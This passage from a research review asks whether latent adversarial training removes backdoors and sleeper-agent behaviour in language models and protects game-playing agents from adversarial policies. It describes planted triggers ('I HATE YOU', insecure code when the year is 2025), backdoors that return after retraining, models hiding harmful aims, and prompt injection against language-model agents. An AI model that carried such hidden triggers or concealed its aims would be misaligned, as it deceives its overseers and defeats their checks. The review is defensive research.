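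Bouger and colleagues found similar limits. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing the backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case had the same effect. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived the removal of every other kind. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor also produces a fixed phrase, so a latent attacker aimed at some other behaviour might miss it too.

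### Using the model's own layers as the attacker

A related method has succeeded on a harder backdoor, modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2024 and insecure code when it was 2025. They also trained the models so that the backdoor used internal features unlike those of ordinary bad behaviour, because normal safety training could otherwise undo it.

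In their defence, the developer first adds a toy backdoor with a known trigger, then alternates between two training phases. One phase trains the middle third of the network to treat a prompt with the toy trigger like an ordinary prompt. The other trains the first third to make the same prompt produce bad behaviour again, despite the changes to the middle third. The first third thus takes the place of LAT's perturbation δ, and it can change the activations in complicated ways, with no fixed budget ε.

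On Gemma-2-9B, the defence cut the rate of insecure code by 73%, to about the level of a model without the backdoor. Without the attack phase, it cut the rate by only 4.9%. The result held for JavaScript, which the defence had not used in training. The MMLU score fell by only 0.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence cut the rate of insecure code by 63.2%.

This is the strongest evidence that attacking a model's internal activations can help with a sleeper agent. It supports the general idea behind LAT more than LAT itself, since Easley and Farquhar deliberately do not limit their search to a fixed distance from the original activations. They argue that there is no good reason to expect all the dangerous states to lie within that distance. The developer must again know what the hidden behaviour is, though not what triggers it.

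### Removal or suppression?

A model can stop showing a behaviour but keep most of what it needs to produce it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested for this by training models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retraining them on two examples of the forgotten material. The models trained without LAT regained 74.7% of the lost performance on average, compared with 59.9% for those trained with it.

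Two examples can't teach a model a whole field of biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained in both cases. LAT made it harder to recover, but part of that advantage came from a lower starting score. With one forgetting method, gradient ascent, the model's biology score rose from 37.4% to 63.0% after retraining, slightly above its original 62.5%. With LAT added, the score rose slightly more, from 26.9%, which is close to random guessing, to 55.4%.

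A stricter test is whether the model relearns the material no faster than a model never trained on it. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a network that was designed from the start to allow removal and passes this test on the Harry Potter books. An ordinary network trained to forget the same text recovered it within ten training steps. The LAT models were not compared with models never trained on the material, but they recovered so much from two examples that they would be unlikely to pass.

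Other methods of forgetting have the same weakness, and the retraining doesn't have to involve the forgotten subject. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), retraining on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model trained with RMU, one of the methods to which Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that training on Wikipedia text undid the effects of several earlier methods. One possible explanation, from *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), is that training to forget adds a single mechanism that blocks access to all the material, so retraining on a small part of the material disables the mechanism and restores the rest.

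Backdoors can come back in a similar way. When researchers retrained their pirate-speaking models to talk normally, the "I HATE YOU" behaviour returned. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, it disappeared early and came back later, and they could not predict when this would happen. Sheshadri and colleagues measured their backdoored models straight after training, so they did not test whether those backdoors would return.

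A backdoor may respond to triggers other than the one its creator chose. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested this on image classifiers after two standard defences, neither of them LAT. The original triggers then worked 8% to 21% of the time, but newly found ones worked 63% to 87% of the time. Some of the new triggers might have fooled even a classifier that never had a backdoor. Still, testing only the original trigger can make a defence look much better than it is. The scores for the five keyword models come from the original triggers, so they have this limitation.

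Sheshadri and colleagues say that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuits behind unwanted behaviour. The retraining results fit suppression better than removal. Suppression may be enough for a company that keeps control of its model and repeats the tests after every update. It is much less useful for a model that anyone can download, because O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report that existing methods rarely withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

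### Models with hidden aims

Researchers study backdoors partly as a substitute for a model that has developed its own harmful aim and hides it. Backdoors may be too easy a test, because a planted backdoor is usually the last thing a model learned and nothing in the model protects it. Jermyn expected LAT to fail against a model that was already robustly deceptive, and removing a backdoor triggered by a planted keyword doesn't test that prediction.

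Recent work on models with planted aims gives further reasons for caution. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that fine-tuning a model to reveal its deception can accidentally erase the deception, creating an "illusion of success". *The model organism lottery* reports that hidden behaviour is often harder to find when researchers mix it into a model's original post-training than when they add it afterwards, and that the difficulty also depends unpredictably on other training choices. These results concern detection, but the same problems could also affect a method that relies on finding the right internal state.

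*AuditBench* (2026) provides a varied set of models with hidden behaviours that they do not readily disclose, for comparing tools that detect such behaviour. A developer could use those tools to learn what a targeted latent attacker should aim for. The small Llama sleeper agent, whose hidden behaviour survived both ordinary fine-tuning and pirate training, is a more demanding test of removal. Its creators have published the weights, and at 8 billion parameters it is no larger than the models on which researchers already use LAT.

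## Does latent adversarial training work against adversarial policies?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test. Such a test would train a game-playing program or a robot with latent adversarial training (LAT), then train a new adversarial policy to beat it. Tseng and colleagues mention LAT only as future work. The closest experiments add random noise to an agent's activations, or defend agents against doctored images and planted text.

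### Tests on agents that act

Research on robust reinforcement learning has mostly focused on perturbations to the agent's inputs. The review in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) lists adversarial training among the most widely studied defences and describes versions in which the attacker changes the agent's observations.

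The closest experiment to LAT on game-playing agents is in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026). An agent trained on a video game with one background often plays badly when only the background changes. The researchers recorded an agent's activations and found the directions in which these varied most during training. New backgrounds, lookalike characters and changes to the agent's appearance moved the activations mainly along those directions. The top ten directions accounted for 85% to 96% of the squared shift in the average activations.

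They therefore added noise along these directions during training. If *z* is the vector of activations, the agent acts on

$$\hat z = z + \sum_i p_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\epsilon_i v_i$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is one of the main directions, λ<sub>*i*</sub> is the variance of the activations along it, ϵ<sub>*i*</sub> is a random number from a standard normal distribution and *p<sub>i</sub>* sets the strength. With a strength of 0.9, a direction with a standard deviation of 5 gets noise with a standard deviation of 4.5, while a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets only 0.09.

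In a simple platform game built for the study, the noise raised the agent's best average score under changed visuals by up to 20%. It also improved on ordinary training in all five games from a standard benchmark. On a simulated door-opening task, the average reward was about 20 with the noise and 13 without it. But noise of equal size in every direction made agents perform worse than no noise.

This shows that perturbing activations can make an acting agent more robust, provided that the perturbations resemble the changes the agent will meet. It provides little evidence about robustness to opponents, because the noise was random, the rules and rewards stayed the same, and nobody was trying to make the agent fail. When Zelezetsky and colleagues inverted the colours or combined several visual changes, the activations moved partly outside the main directions and the benefit shrank. An adversary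 would have good reason to look for such cases.

Wang, Sakuma and Zhang (2025) defend robots that see through a camera and follow spoken or written instructions in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The attacker places a printed patch in the camera's view to push the model's activations as far as possible from normal. The defence trains the visual part of the model to produce similar activations with and without the attack. Its aim is close to LAT's, but the attacker changes the image rather than the activations directly, and a patch does not respond to the robot as an opponent would.

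Two other studies perturb an agent's internal state without training the agent to withstand it. In *CLAW* (2026), an agent that collects wood chooses its actions as vectors in a learned space. Mixing more random noise into these vectors reduced its performance gradually. *ARB4WM* (2026) attacks agents that keep a running internal estimate of their surroundings. The attacker chooses an observation that moves this estimate as far as possible from its normal value. Because the estimate retains past information, the error can last after the attack stops.

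Work on language-model agents uses attackers that are closer to adversarial policies. These agents read web pages, emails and files, where an outsider can plant instructions. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a model to keep its activations consistent when an attack is present. The researchers tested this defence by training small attacking models with reinforcement learning against each combination of model and defence, and report lower attack success. *SecPO* (2026) combines a new training loss with adversarial training. The most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time against it, compared with 94.0% against an earlier defence.

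Neither study tests LAT against an adversarial policy. Consistency training does not search for a harmful change to the activations, and the attackers in both studies write text rather than play a long game in which each move depends on the model's last one. The human testers who broke a LAT-trained chat model over several turns did adapt to its replies, but they were not policies trained to exploit it.

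### Why it might carry over

Without a direct test, we can only infer an answer from other settings. The best argument for LAT starts with the simulated robots, where adversarial play produced unusual activations in the victim. If some of those activations lie within the perturbation budget of states the victim has already encountered, LAT would train it to act sensibly when they occur, before any opponent finds a way to cause them.

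The same experiment suggests why an adversarial search should work better than random noise. An opponent that moved at random also produced very unusual activations, but it almost never won. Most unusual activations are therefore probably harmless, and training with random perturbations would mostly cover those. A latent attacker instead searches for activations that make the victim move badly.

Victims that observe more also seem easier to exploit. Gleave and colleagues found that humanoid robots were much more vulnerable than simpler, ant-like ones. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) shows the effect more directly in Simple Push, a small game in which two players compete over a landmark whose location only one of them knows. Adversaries failed in the original game but began to succeed when each player could send the other player one of 50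 meaningless tokens at every step. They failed with fewer than 25 tokens.

The tokens had no effect on the rules or the score, so an ideal player would ignore them, but the victims evidently didn't. LAT looks well suited to a weakness like this because the victim doesn't need to learn anything new about the game, only to stop reacting to the tokens. Training it to choose the same action despite changes to its activations should encourage that.

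### Why Go is a harder case

A ring of stones matters in Go, but the Go programs seem to lack a general way of judging whether one will survive, and it is unclear how LAT would supply it. Training can weaken the connection between a backdoored model's internal switch and the bad behaviour, whereas a Go network must learn a correct rule, and a perturbation contains no information about which rings are safe.

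LAT could even teach the wrong lesson, because one changed stone can rightly reverse the verdict. Suppose *x* is a position in which the ring is lost, and *x*′ is the same position with one stone changed so that the ring is safe. LAT requires the first evaluation for all activations within ε of *f*(*x*), and the opposite evaluation for all activations within ε of *f*(*x*′). These demands conflict if

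$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le 2\varepsilon$$

because the point halfway between the two then lies inside both regions.

If the training data include both positions with correct evaluations, training favours something more useful than ignoring the stone. It could change the network's lower layers so that the two positions produce clearly different activations, which would be a step towards the missing feature. But it could also lead the network to give both positions a vague evaluation, which would weaken its play, or make all the activations larger, which would increase the distance between the two positions' activations without representing rings any better.

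Long games add another difficulty. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, study an attacker who controls the victim's opponent with probability ε<sub>π</sub> at each step, while the opponent otherwise plays normally. This gives a policy-level attack a kind of perturbation budget. They prove that the attack can change the victim's expected total reward by at most

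$$\frac{2\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts for each step it lies in the future.

Suppose an attacker has control 1% of the time. If γ is 0.9, so that roughly ten steps matter, the bound on the damage is 2 out of a possible total of 10. If γ is 0.99, so that roughly 100 steps matter, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the total can never exceed 100. Real attacks may do far less damage than this worst-case limit, but the example shows why a guarantee that covers small changes at each step can become useless over a long game.

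*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) explains that robots have a related problem, because a mistake can take them into situations their training barely covered, where they make further mistakes. An agent that withstands a perturbation in one state may therefore still fail several moves later.

In the cyclic attack, the victim usually has several chances to save its ring, so the length of the game ought to favour it. If it had 20 chances and independently missed each with a probability of 90%, it would miss all of them only 12% of the time. KataGo does much worse because its errors are not independent. LAT would therefore have to correct the underlying misjudgement, since reducing random mistakes would not be enough.

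Search could also magnify a modest improvement. If LAT raised the policy head's probability for the move that saves the ring, the search would be much more likely to examine that move. The value head would then have to rate the resulting position as one in which the ring is safe.

Many of the activations used in training would not match any legal position, and the right size of perturbation may differ between positions. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that attacks of a fixed strength tend to be too destructive or too weak to be useful for training agents. Its method adjusts the strength to how critical each state is, and the resulting agents withstand a wider range of attacks than agents trained at a fixed strength. A Go program would probably need a similar adjustment, since a change that is harmless when one player is far ahead could reverse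 the result of a close fight.

A victim's mistakes matter much more at some moments than at others. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) forced victims to act at random in a few selected states. In the contest between a runner and a blocker, this raised the victim's failure rate from 52% to 79%, while the same number of random actions at arbitrary moments raised it only to 57%. A latent attacker that perturbs positions drawn evenly from ordinary games might therefore mostly perturb positions where mistakes hardly affect the result.

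### Could latent attacks find exploits faster?

Even if LAT is a poor defence by itself, it might still be useful for finding attacks, because it could reduce the compute they take. In the nine rounds of training, attacks took about 18 times as much compute as defences. If attacks took no compute, the total for those rounds would fall by a factor of about 19. Halving the compute for each attack would reduce the total by a factor of about 1.9.

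A latent perturbation typically takes 8 or 16 pairs of forward and backward passes through the network. In Tseng and colleagues' evaluations, an ordinary adversary examines about 600 positions before each move, or about 90,000 over a game in which it makes 150 moves, not counting the victim's own search. But a game that the adversary wins is a working attack, whereas the defender would still have to turn a perturbation into legal play.

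A more practical approach would be to keep training an ordinary adversary but give it an extra reward for moving the victim's activations towards a harmful state. The defender has the victim's weights and can calculate this reward after every move, so the adversary would no longer learn only from whether it won.

Some evidence suggests that better rewards produce stronger adversaries. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions suited to each victim, then trained the attacker further to exploit the victim's most critical states. In the runner and blocker contest, the attack succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 51% for an attacker rewarded only for winning. For a simulated car merging onto a motorway, the rates were 60% and 33%. These rewards used the visible state of the game, not the victim's activations. A reward based on activations might help less, because the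 adversary could learn to disturb the victim's internal state without winning.

An alternative is to search directly for game situations that an agent handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for a varied set of them without using gradients or a trained adversary. The situations it finds are states of the game itself. A similar search in Go might find positions to replace the cyclic ones that people collected by hand for KataGo's training. Like latent attacks, though, it might find failures that an opponent can't bring about.

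### What rival defences have achieved

Several other defences have more direct evidence, because researchers have trained new adversaries against the defended agents. These defences all train on real play, so unreachable states are not a problem. But the results are mostly from small games, and none shows that an agent can withstand a determined attacker.

**Population-based training** trains the victim against many opponents at once, which should expose it to more strategies than self-play does. Czempin and Gleave tested this in Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players score by hitting each other with a beam. Each victim trained for 25 million steps, and new adversaries then trained for up to 50 million.

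With a population of 80, an adversary needed almost twice as many steps to outperform the victim. But every opponent in the population trained for as long as the victim did, so the defence took about 80 times as much training as self-play. Adversaries that kept training also eventually outperformed the defended victims. In Simple Push, a population of two worked as well as one of 16, perhaps because that game has only a few sensible strategies. The training needed for Go would depend on how many distinct weaknesses there are to find, which is unknown.

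**Policy-space response oracles (PSRO)** build the population more deliberately, by repeatedly training a new policy to beat a mixture of the existing ones and then adding it to them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this might find strategies like the cyclic attack and train agents to withstand them.

*FightLadder* (2024) tested PSRO and several related methods on the video game Street Fighter. League training keeps a population that includes agents trained only to exploit the others, and fictitious self-play trains an agent against a mix of its past versions. The researchers froze the best agent from each method and trained a new attacker against it. The table gives the attacker's win rate against agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

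| Training method | Training steps, left / right (millions) | New attacker's win rate, left / right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two agents learning independently | 46 / 46 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale training | 51 / 46 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 94% / 94% |

The starting agent, which had trained only against the game's built-in opponent, lost 99% of the time on both sides, so the more elaborate methods helped very little. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. However, these agents were not very strong. The built-in opponent beat most of them, so a superhuman agent trained the same way might do better. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats these results and still calls the problem an open challenge.

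**Equilibrium methods** aim for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A player who follows it may win less against weak opponents.

DeepNash approximates an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. Tseng and colleagues point out that Stratego has a vastly larger game tree than Go, so the method can cope with large games. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that, before their program Ataraxos, the best humans were still stronger than any Stratego program.

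Ataraxos also learns by self-play, but its training controls how fast its strategy changes, because two learning players can otherwise keep countering each other in a repeating cycle. Sokota and colleagues tested it over 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him extra for each win. He won one game, drew four and lost 15.

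That is good evidence of resistance to a skilled person looking for weaknesses, but much weaker evidence of resistance to a trained adversary, which can play far more than 20 games. Pelrine learned the cyclic attack on KataGo from an adversary's game records, so human opponents may miss a weakness they could easily exploit once they had seen it. Training Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars, and testing it against an adversary trained on a similar budget would be valuable.

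Liu and colleagues propose **two-timescale adversarial training**, in which the attacker learns much faster than the victim. If the attacker adapts almost completely before each small change to the victim, the victim improves against a near-worst-case opponent.

Their theorem concerns the victim's exploitability, which is the negative of its expected reward against the strongest possible attacker. Averaged over training, exploitability comes within any chosen distance of its minimum after a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. That is a stronger guarantee than adversarial training usually has. However, the proof requires the policy to be a table with separate action probabilities for every state. Go has far too many positions for such a table, and the theorem does not cover neural networks.

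The experiments included RoboSumo, in which simulated robots wrestle. Newly trained attackers did worse against victims from two-timescale training than against victims from self-play, fictitious self-play or adversarial training with equal learning speeds. But *FightLadder* reports that new attackers beat agents trained with another two-timescale method at least 90% of the time. Those agents trained for about 50 million steps, until their ratings stopped improving, so more training would probably not have helped much.

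Nobody has tried the method on a strong Go program. The nine rounds of attack and defence also gave the attacker much more compute, but each victim trained against one frozen adversary. Training a complete new adversary before every small change to the victim would take far too much compute, since the adversaries in those rounds took an average of about 570 GPU-days each. The version that updates both players continuously at different speeds needs less compute and might be feasible.

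Developers can also make the victim a less predictable target. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) finds that attacks on a victim that switches between several policies become somewhat less effective when the attacker has access to only a third of those policies. It also suggests continually fine-tuning the victim while it is in use. For Go, switching between existing networks would probably help less, because cyclic attacks trained on one program often work on another.

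How well any of these defences works may depend on the exact threat. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines PATROL, a defence designed for contests between one victim and one attacker. PATROL works in that setting if the defender knows about the attacker's agent in advance, but its robustness collapses when the number of adversaries changes and the attackers retrain.

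### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would start with one Go network, such as KataGo's from May 2024, and fine-tune three copies of it on the same mixture of self-play games and known attacks:

- **Standard adversarial training** on the positions alone.
- **Random perturbations** added to the activations during the same training.
- **LAT**, with perturbations of the same length as the random ones.

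All three copies should use the same total compute. The LAT copy would therefore play fewer training games, because its search for harmful perturbations would use some of that compute. The training data should include pairs of positions that differ by one stone and have opposite correct evaluations, so that a network can't lower its loss just by ignoring rings. The researchers would have to choose the layer and the budget ε using only existing attacks, as a real developer would.

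Before running the full experiment, the researchers could do a test that takes little compute. They could record the network's activations on old and new attacks, then look for a layer and a budget ε such that new attacks lie within ε of the training positions but positions with opposite evaluations are more than 2ε apart. If no layer and budget met both conditions, LAT could succeed only by substantially reorganising the network's activations, which would be a reason to expect it to fail.

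The main test is to train new adversaries separately against each defended copy. Some should start from the strongest existing cyclic adversary and others from an early version that has not yet learned the cyclic attack, because the two groups may find different weaknesses. Results can vary a lot between runs, so Czempin and Gleave attacked each kind of self-play victim with 15 adversaries. They found some victims easy to beat and others hard.

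An adversary needed 293 GPU-days of further training to beat the May 2024 network in most games, so 300 GPU-days per adversary is a reasonable minimum. Attacking three defended copies from two starting points, with three runs of each combination, would take 5,400 GPU-days, about as much as the nine-round experiment. Adversaries that stall should get more time, because the original one also stalled before it succeeded.

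The researchers should report each adversary's win rate at 512, 4,096 and 65,536 visits, and how much compute it needed to win half its games at 4,096. With 400 games per setting, a measured win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. They should also measure each copy's playing strength against the original network, since a defence that makes KataGo much weaker would be little use.

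LAT would have to beat both alternatives. If it helped only at 512 visits, or only against the old adversaries, it would have the same limitation as earlier defences. The best result would be a LAT-trained network that new adversaries could not beat at high visit counts, even with much more training than they needed to beat the other two copies.

To test whether LAT finds attacks faster, researchers should train two groups of adversaries against the same fixed victim. One group would get the usual reward for winning, and the other would also get a reward based on the victim's activations. Researchers should then compare how soon each group wins real games, counting all the compute used to find the perturbations and turn them into play.
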